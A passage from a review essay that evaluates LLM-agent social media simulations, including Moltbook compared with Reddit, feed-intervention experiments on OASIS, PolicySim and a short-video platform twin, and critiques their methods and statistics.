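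*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities, on subjects such as philosophy and trading, with Reddit communities of the same names during Moltbook's first two weeks.

| Measure | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Texts per author | 14.8 | 2.3 |
| Share of texts by the top 1% of authors | 47.7% | 13.5% |
| Authors active in more than one of the five communities | 33.8% | 0.5% |
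| Words in posts that express negative emotion | 1.0% | 2.9% |

The most active agents on Moltbook wrote far more than their human counterparts because no budget limited them, whereas those on the simulated Voat forum wrote far too little. The busiest Moltbook agent produced 4,219 texts in the two weeks, nearly 20 times the Reddit maximum. LLM agents therefore easily produce a heavy-tailed distribution of activity, but without calibration it may be far too unequal.

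Some other patterns do resemble those of human platforms. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few Moltbook posts attract a large share of the comments, and that new comments taper off at roughly the same rate as on Twitter. But while upvotes on Reddit grow roughly in proportion to the number of comments, a Moltbook discussion with ten times as many comments has only about six times as many upvotes (10^0.79). Discussions are also shallow, with even large ones typically reaching a depth of only three.

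Agents seldom talk back and forth. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, compared six months of Moltbook with six months of Reddit in 2008, just after Reddit first let users create communities. Users answered each other much less often on Moltbook, where a typical pattern was one agent commenting on two others and getting no answer from either. The posts in a Moltbook community also became less related to its name over time, while Reddit's communities stayed fairly constant.

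Moltbook shows little sign of the social influence reported for Chirper. A study summarised by the technology news site The Decoder looked for lasting changes in agents' behaviour caused by interaction, beyond what the LLM would have done anyway. It found none and called Moltbook "socially hollow".

### How much of Moltbook was written by people?

Moltbook could not check whether a post came from an agent acting alone. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that a flaw let outsiders post as any agent.

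Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to detect human steering from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at regular intervals, and an owner who intervenes makes the intervals irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their mean, and classified agents as autonomous if the result was below 0.5 and human-influenced if it was above 1. Among 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six most famous episodes, such as the agents' invented religion, began with a clearly autonomous agent.

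As a check, Li used a 44-hour shutdown after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 87.7% posted at irregular intervals, compared with 36.9% overall. This is consistent with their owners paying close attention.

But the shutdown could also have distorted the measure. An agent that posted every four hours for the fortnight, except during the shutdown, would have 73 intervals of four hours and one of 44. That gives a mean of 4.5 hours, a standard deviation of 4.6 and a score of about 1.02, so this perfectly regular agent would count as human-influenced unless the calculation leaves out the gap. The 54.8% may therefore be too high, although the evidence that many accounts were steered does not depend on that figure.

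Steering also affects the comparison with Reddit. Li found that four accounts, posting within fractions of a second of each other, had written 32% of all comments in the first two weeks. Goyal and colleagues' data cover almost the same days, so some of the extreme inequality they found may come from a few people running scripts.

### Same profiles, different LLMs

Researchers who observe Moltbook usually can't tell which LLM runs an account, so they can't separate the LLM's effect from that of the owner's instructions. Roytburg and Ippolito separated the two in an experiment published in October 2026. They took profiles from real Moltbook agents, each with a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts, and ran them on five open LLMs of similar size in a small simulated network. They rotated the assignments so that the same profile ran on different LLMs. No agent was told which LLM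 ran the others.

The table shows how much of the variation in comments per post each factor explained across 214 runs.

| LLMs in the network | Agents | Explained by the LLM | Explained by the profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 30 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Agents running on OpenAI's gpt-oss received 1.42 times their proportional share of comments. The same profile averaged 11.5 comments per post when run on gpt-oss but 8.9 when run on Mistral's Magistral.

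The result is clear in networks with four LLMs, but in networks with two it depends on which LLMs are included. When Roytburg and Ippolito left out all runs with the Chinese model GLM-4, an agent's LLM explained only 2.3% of the variation in the two-LLM networks, while its profile explained 13.3%. The networks with more LLMs also had more agents, and those with four never included Google's Gemma, so the number of LLMs may not be the only reason the LLM's influence grew.

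The LLM affected an agent's popularity through what it wrote. Once the team accounted for the style and length of an agent's posts, knowing its LLM or profile barely improved predictions of its popularity. The LLMs differed in style. For example, gpt-oss often used technical phrases such as "audit trail", while GLM-4 often wrote that something "resonates deeply". A classifier identified the LLM behind a text 92% of the time. It identified the profile 33% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing among the 43 profiles, so the profiles also affected the writing.

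In a network that mixes LLMs, an agent may become popular because of phrases its LLM tends to use, which is a problem for anyone who uses LLM agents to study what makes people influential. Using one LLM for every agent hides the problem, because they all share those phrases, but the results may change with a different LLM.

### A baseline for digital twins

Neither site is a digital twin, because nobody fitted either one to a particular human platform. Moltbook copies Reddit's design, but its agents don't correspond to Reddit users, and owners chose their agents' interests and schedules. Moltbook's low reciprocity is therefore not a failed prediction about Reddit.

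The two sites are more useful as an uncalibrated baseline for digital twins. If uncalibrated agents already produce a pattern, reproducing it is only weak evidence that a twin is accurate. For instance, the distribution of comments per post on Moltbook is heavy-tailed, so a twin of Reddit should have to match the actual share of comments that go to Reddit's top posts, not just produce a heavy tail. Matching how often users reply to each other would be stronger evidence, because uncalibrated agents get this wrong.

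As baselines, though, both sites have too many unknowns. If a twin does better than Moltbook, the reason could be its calibration, its LLM or the absence of people running scripts. A better baseline would be a second version of the twin with the same LLM and feed, but with generic profiles and no activity data from real users. Researchers could repeat the comparison with several LLMs to see whether calibration helps with all of them.

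## Testing feed changes against a human experiment

Most of the comparisons described so far check a simulation against a platform under only one feed, so they can't show whether agents respond to a changed feed as people would. Larooij and Törnberg did change the feed, but had no human results to compare with the effects of their six interventions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, published by Li, Wertz and colleagues in November 2026, compares a simulated feed change with a similar change that other researchers had tested on people.

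### Five versions of a feed

The team wanted to know how a platform could get its users to engage more with reliable news. They ran GPT-4o-mini agents on OASIS, the simulator that had replayed Twitter cascades. Each agent had a name, username, age, gender and education level, but no interests or political leaning. In each of 20 steps, an agent received 40 real tweets, drawn at random from about 467,000 and sorted newest first by invented timestamps. It could like, comment, repost or follow.

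The agents wrote no posts of their own, and nothing one agent did changed another agent's feed. The simulation therefore consists of thousands of separate readers. This is enough to test how individuals respond, but it leaves out the knock-on effects that are a main reason for simulating a whole platform.

Li and colleagues assigned the agents at random to five conditions:

- **Control.** The feed stayed as it was, with a news post from one of 35 selected outlets turning up now and then.
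- **Two added posts.** Two news posts replaced two randomly chosen tweets.
- **Four added posts.** Four news posts replaced four tweets.
- **Top of the feed.** The agent got two added posts, but in first and third place.
- **Celebrity.** The agent got two added posts in random places, but they appeared to come from celebrities such as Taylor Swift or LeBron James.

The table gives the results. An engagement is one like, comment, repost or follow, and the engagement figures are estimates from a statistical model.

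| Condition | News posts per feed | News engagements per step | News as a share of all engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.52 | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two added posts | 2.49 | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four added posts | 4.46 | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Celebrity | 2.49 | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Top of the feed | 2.49 | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Every difference between conditions was statistically significant, even the one between 0.363 and 0.347, but significance is easy to reach with thousands of agents running on the same LLM. It shows that GPT-4o-mini responds consistently to a change in its input and is not evidence about how people would respond.

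The team also found that the effects held for agents of every age, gender and education level. But these attributes hardly affected how the agents behaved. The largest gap between education levels was about 21%, whereas adding two posts increased news engagement more than eightfold. The effects may have been consistent across groups because the agents were so similar.

### The comparison with YouTube

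The human results come from a field experiment reported in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (Yu, Haroon and colleagues, 2024). In the experiment, 2,142 frequent YouTube users installed a browser extension for a month. For one group, the extension played news videos in a hidden tab for two weeks so that YouTube's algorithm would recommend more news. These users watched about one more news video per active day.

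A like on X and a video watched on YouTube are different things, and the two experiments added different amounts of news. Li and colleagues therefore divided each effect by its "dose":

effect per point of exposure = (increase in news as a share of engagement) / (increase in news as a share of the feed)

For YouTube, engagement means videos watched and the feed means videos recommended. All increases are in percentage points.

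| | Two added posts | Four added posts | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in exposure | 4.93 | 9.86 | 11.99 |
| Increase in engagement | 6.55 | 10.98 | 16.29 |
| Effect per point of exposure | 1.33 | 1.11 | 1.36 |

This result is encouraging because it tests the effect of a change, which a simulation used as a laboratory has to predict correctly. The simulated effect had the same direction as the effect in the human experiment and was similar in size, even though the team had not calibrated the agents on the YouTube data.

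It is still weak evidence, mainly because a very crude simulation would have done almost as well. Suppose an agent ignores what posts say and engages with every twentieth one. If news rises from 1.29% to 6.22% of its feed, as it did with two added posts, the news share of its engagements shows the same change. Its effect per point of exposure is exactly 1, however many posts are added. The simulation's result for four added posts, 1.11, is closer to that than to the result for the YouTube users.

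The result for four posts is also more relevant, because its dose is much closer to the dose on YouTube. The close match between 1.33 and 1.36 comes from comparing a small dose in the simulation with a large one on YouTube, which matters because the effect per point fell as the dose rose. At similar doses, the simulated effect was 18% too small.

The match depends on how one calculates it, too. Yu and colleagues had reported a difference in exposure of about 8.73 points. Li and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the YouTube study, recalculated it from the raw data so that it covered the same users and days as the effect. That seems a reasonable correction, but with the original figure the YouTube ratio would have been 1.87. On the simulation's side, the team also tried averaging the news share of each single step instead of using overall shares. That gives increases of 4.5 and 7.6 points,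 and ratios of only 0.91 and 0.77. (The overall shares are closer to the method of the YouTube study, so they are the better choice for this comparison.)

The experiments also differed in whether viewing affected later recommendations. On YouTube, a user who watched a recommended news video was likely to be recommended more, so the added exposure was partly a result of the added viewing. In the simulation, every feed was drawn at random each time.

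The team also dropped every agent that took no action in any of the 20 steps, which reduced the number of agents from 15,000 to 13,835. The control group kept 2,447 agents and the other groups between 2,827 and 2,878. If each group started with about 3,000, the control group lost 18% and the others 4–6%, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable. This probably didn't inflate the effects on the number of news engagements, since the dropped agents had none and including them would have lowered the control group's figure most. But many people on real platforms read without ever reacting, and a simulation that removes such users can't show how a new feed affects them.

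Finally, the comparison covers only one kind of change, adding news. The YouTube study also included a harder test that the team could have used. The extension showed another group of users a banner about the benefits of news, with a link to YouTube's news section, and this had no observable effect on what they watched. LLMs are trained to follow suggestions in their input, so agents might well respond to a banner that people ignore. Correctly predicting no effect would therefore be more convincing than predicting that users watch more news when they are shown more of it.

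### Why the largest effect is the least secure

Moving two news posts to the top of the feed produced over four times as much engagement as adding four posts in random places. This looks like the most useful result for a platform, but it may reflect how an LLM reads more than how people do.

In the control condition, 70% of engagements went to the first three posts. Agents engaged with 85% of the ordinary posts in first place, but only 0.7% of those from eleventh place down. Content made little difference at the top, where ordinary posts received an average of 0.99 actions and news posts 0.94. Presumably any other kind of post would have gained about as much from the move.

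People also favour the top of a feed, but far less than the agents do. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's front page with the same ten posts in different orders, and asked them to pick one to three posts to read. Moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place lowered its odds of being picked by about 40%, so a post with a 20% chance at the top would have about a 13% chance further down. Among the agents, the odds of engagement were about 800 times lower from eleventh place down than in first place. The two experiments used different feed lengths and tasks, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

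The likely cause is that an agent receives all 40 posts as one long text and returns all its actions at once, instead of scrolling. Li and colleagues cite earlier research showing that how LLMs use information depends on its position in a long input. The top of the feed is also the start of the text, so nobody can tell whether the agents responded to a post's prominence or to its place in the text. The team acknowledges this and advises caution about the size of the effect.

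Other LLM agents are less sensitive to order. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that when items appeared in random order, most LLMs showed little position bias and humans showed more. Even a small bias can matter when agents influence each other, because an item that happens to be at the top early on may collect recommendations and stay there. An agent's profile may also affect its sensitivity to order. In *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026), agents with structured profiles made more consistent choices when the order changed than agents with only a raw record of past interactions. Agents whose profiles contain only age, gender and education have little basis for choosing a post far down the feed over the first one.

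Shuffling the posts in the LLM's input and stating each post's screen position in words could separate the two explanations. So could showing an agent one post at a time and letting it decide whether to scroll on. If the top position's advantage then shrank to near the human figure, the result would be much more credible.

The celebrity result has other problems. When the same two posts appeared under celebrity names instead of the outlets' own, likes barely changed, while reposts nearly tripled and follows rose about fivefold. An agent that followed "Taylor Swift" after reading a news post was counted as engaging with news. The general instructions also told agents that they might see posts from celebrities marked as verified, which drew attention to the feature being tested.

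No comparable human study exists for either the top-of-feed or the celebrity condition. Li and colleagues suggest making predictions with the simulation first and then running the experiment on people. This would be a stronger test than the YouTube comparison, because the researchers could not choose a method of calculation after seeing the human result.

### Crowded feeds, norms and popularity

Researchers can also check whether agents respond to a feed in the ways that theories of human behaviour predict. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents engage with a smaller share of posts when there are more, do what they believe others do, and favour posts that are already popular.

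The team used a version of OASIS with 558 agents based on users of Weibo, a Chinese site similar to X. The agents ran on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters and discussed the AI company DeepSeek for one simulated day. They could read, like, repost or quote (repost with a comment). The team varied the number of posts an agent saw at a time (7, 10, 18 or 33) and what its instructions said about other users. One version said nothing about them, one described liking as typical (about 80% of reactions), and one described reposting as typical.

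All three responses went in the expected direction, but they differ in how much they prove.

Without information about other users, the odds of engaging with a given post were 73% lower in a feed of 33 posts than in a feed of seven. Peng and colleagues take this as consistent with limited attention, but the decline could also appear in agents whose attention is not limited in any human sense. An agent that always liked exactly one post would like 14% of the posts in a feed of seven and 3% in a feed of 33, and the odds would fall by 81%. Total engagements per visit would be a better measure.

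**Norms.** When the instructions included nothing about other users, agents mostly liked posts and almost never reposted them. When the team told them that reposting was typical, reposts made up 62% to 83% of engagements, depending on the number of posts. Because the team controlled the wording, this is good evidence that the wording caused the change. It is less clear whether the agents were responding to a social norm or just following a hint. The team argues that they weren't just following instructions, because they did not reproduce the stated percentages and the effect varied with the feed. However, LLMs often follow instructions imperfectly, and people on Weibo seldom read a statement of how often others repost.

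**Popularity.** Agents were much more likely to engage with posts that already had many likes and reposts. In the baseline condition, the odds rose about a hundredfold with each step on the team's logarithmic popularity scale. The team let popularity develop during the simulation instead of assigning it at random, which preserves the feedback between likes and later likes but makes it hard to tell whether the counts caused the engagement. All the agents ran on the same LLM, so a post that appealed to the first ten would probably have appealed to the eleventh even if the counts had been hidden. Randomly assigned likes, as in the herd experiment on OASIS, would separate the effect of the counts from the appeal of the post. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, the numbers of upvotes and comments had no significant effect on what people picked, although all the posts there were already popular.

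Peng and colleagues collected no human data on the same task, so they tested only the direction of the responses, not their size. Their most useful finding for other researchers may be that the default instructions are not neutral. Agents that almost never repost unless told that reposting is normal will produce small cascades under any feed, and a researcher could easily attribute this to the feed by mistake.

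### PolicySim: a program that chooses the feed

Some researchers have also built simulations that choose a policy for the platform. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) present *PolicySim* as an alternative to testing new feeds on real users, where any harm appears only after the feed has changed.

They trained the agents instead of relying on instructions alone. They first fine-tuned a small Qwen model on posts and actions from TwiBot-20, a collection of Twitter data from 2020. They then trained it to prefer what a real user had done over alternatives the untrained model had produced.

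The feed is controlled by a contextual bandit, a program that repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the rewards which choices work in which circumstances. Here, each option is a pair of one post and one user who might see it. To encourage contact between opposing sides without hostility, the team gave the program this reward for each reaction:

reward = (|*s*₁ − *s*₂| / 2) × *h* × max(0, 1 − 4τ)

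The opinions of the author and the reader, *s*₁ and *s*₂, range from −1 to +1. The weight *h* depends on the type of reaction, and τ is the reaction's toxicity from 0 to 1. If the two users are at opposite extremes, *h* is 1 and the reply has a toxicity of 0.05, the reward is 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. The reward is zero at a toxicity of 0.25 or more.

In a second task, 20% of the agents began by posting a false claim about a gun registry, and the program adjusted how widely each agent's posts were shown. The table compares PolicySim with the original feed and two standard learning methods.

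| Policy | Interactions between opposing sides | Toxicity | Average opinion | Spread of misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 4% | 0.056 | 0.01 | 40% |
| ε-greedy | 14% | 0.043 | 0.18 | 26% |
| UCB | 50% | 0.063 | 0.03 | 30% |
| PolicySim | 56% | 0.039 | 0.38 | 24% |

The gains are large, but the program was trained and tested on the same kind of agents. If those agents are too polite to opponents, the program will learn to put opponents in contact, and on a real platform they might fight. In the misinformation task, the program's reward also depended on which users were misinformed, which a real platform doesn't know. MOSAIC's fact-checker showed that even identifying false posts can be hard.

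PolicySim's feed shifted the average opinion on anti-abortion legislation from almost neutral to 0.38, where a positive score means support. This shift deserves more attention than the improvements, because a platform that adopted the policy to promote dialogue might change its users' politics as a side effect. Huang and colleagues also say the policy made views more diverse, citing a reduced spread of opinions. But a smaller spread would mean less diversity, and the standard deviation barely changed (0.47 before and 0.48 after).

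PolicySim's validation mostly covered single messages and actions. Training raised the agents' score for similarity to real posts from 48 to 58 out of 100, and the share of correctly predicted actions from 61% to 66%. When an LLM scored how suitable the agents were as social media users, PolicySim's agents got 59 out of 100, while an untrained Llama model got 72. When the team moved the agents to Weibo data, they reported only LLM scores of this kind.

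To test opinions, the team gave the agents news about the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion. Average support for anti-abortion laws fell quickly and then gradually rose, which the team says matches the "expected public opinion trajectory". They did not compare it with polls or with what users posted at the time. The sampled data had only 302 ties among 924 users, so at least a third of the users had no ties. The team ran this test with and without the recommender system, and opinions moved further apart when it was on. Choosing a feed is the system's purpose, but the team had no human results to compare with that difference.

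### A twin of a short-video platform

The last system imitates sites such as TikTok, where users swipe through short videos. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divides the platform into four parts: users, videos, viewing and the platform's rules. A researcher can replace one rule, such as the recommender, and keep everything else the same.

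LLMs do much less here than in the other simulations. To save money, the program mainly uses them to write profiles and captions, plan what creators will post and predict trends. Viewers normally follow formulas, and their comments come from templates by default. The program represents each video as a list of numbers, with no pictures or sound. The chance that a viewer skips a video depends on the viewer's attention span and a score for how gripping the opening is. If the viewer keeps watching, the program draws a viewing time at random, adjusted for how well the video fits the viewer's interests.

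One experiment compared three-day posting plans that GPT-4 wrote for creators with plans from a fixed template. Viewing time did not change. Income from viewers' gifts rose by 3.6%, from 5,491 to 5,690 units of virtual money, which the team describes as a clear response. But the standard deviations between runs were 353 and 484, so with 24 runs of each kind the difference could easily be due to chance.

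In another experiment, the platform promoted topics that GPT-4 expected to become popular.

| Measure | No intervention | Fixed rules | GPT-4 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average viewing time (seconds) | 9.656 | 9.674 | 9.785 |
| Inequality of views (Gini coefficient) | 0.886 | 0.893 | 0.964 |
| Diversity of hashtags (bits) | 4.469 | 4.469 | 4.469 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that forecasting which videos would be popular increased engagement without narrowing the range of topics. However, the diversity score and its standard deviation were each the same to three decimal places under all three policies, even though views became much more concentrated. The score therefore probably reflects the videos that creators posted, not the ones that people watched. If so, it can't show whether viewers saw a narrower range. The forecasts are also partly self-fulfilling, since the platform promotes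 whatever GPT-4 predicts will be popular.

The team checked only whether the simulation reproduced broad patterns, such as a few creators earning most of the money. The program largely builds in that pattern by sorting creators into tiers using a heavy-tailed distribution. The team didn't fit the simulation to a particular platform, so it is not a digital twin in the sense used here, despite its name.

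In a smaller test, average viewing time fell by about 1.6 seconds when GPT-4, rather than a template, wrote the users' profiles. The best policy had raised it by 0.13 seconds, so the way users were described changed viewing time about twelve times as much as the policy did. Zhang and colleagues accept that the link between profiles and behaviour would need tuning and that the results would need checking against a platform's logs.
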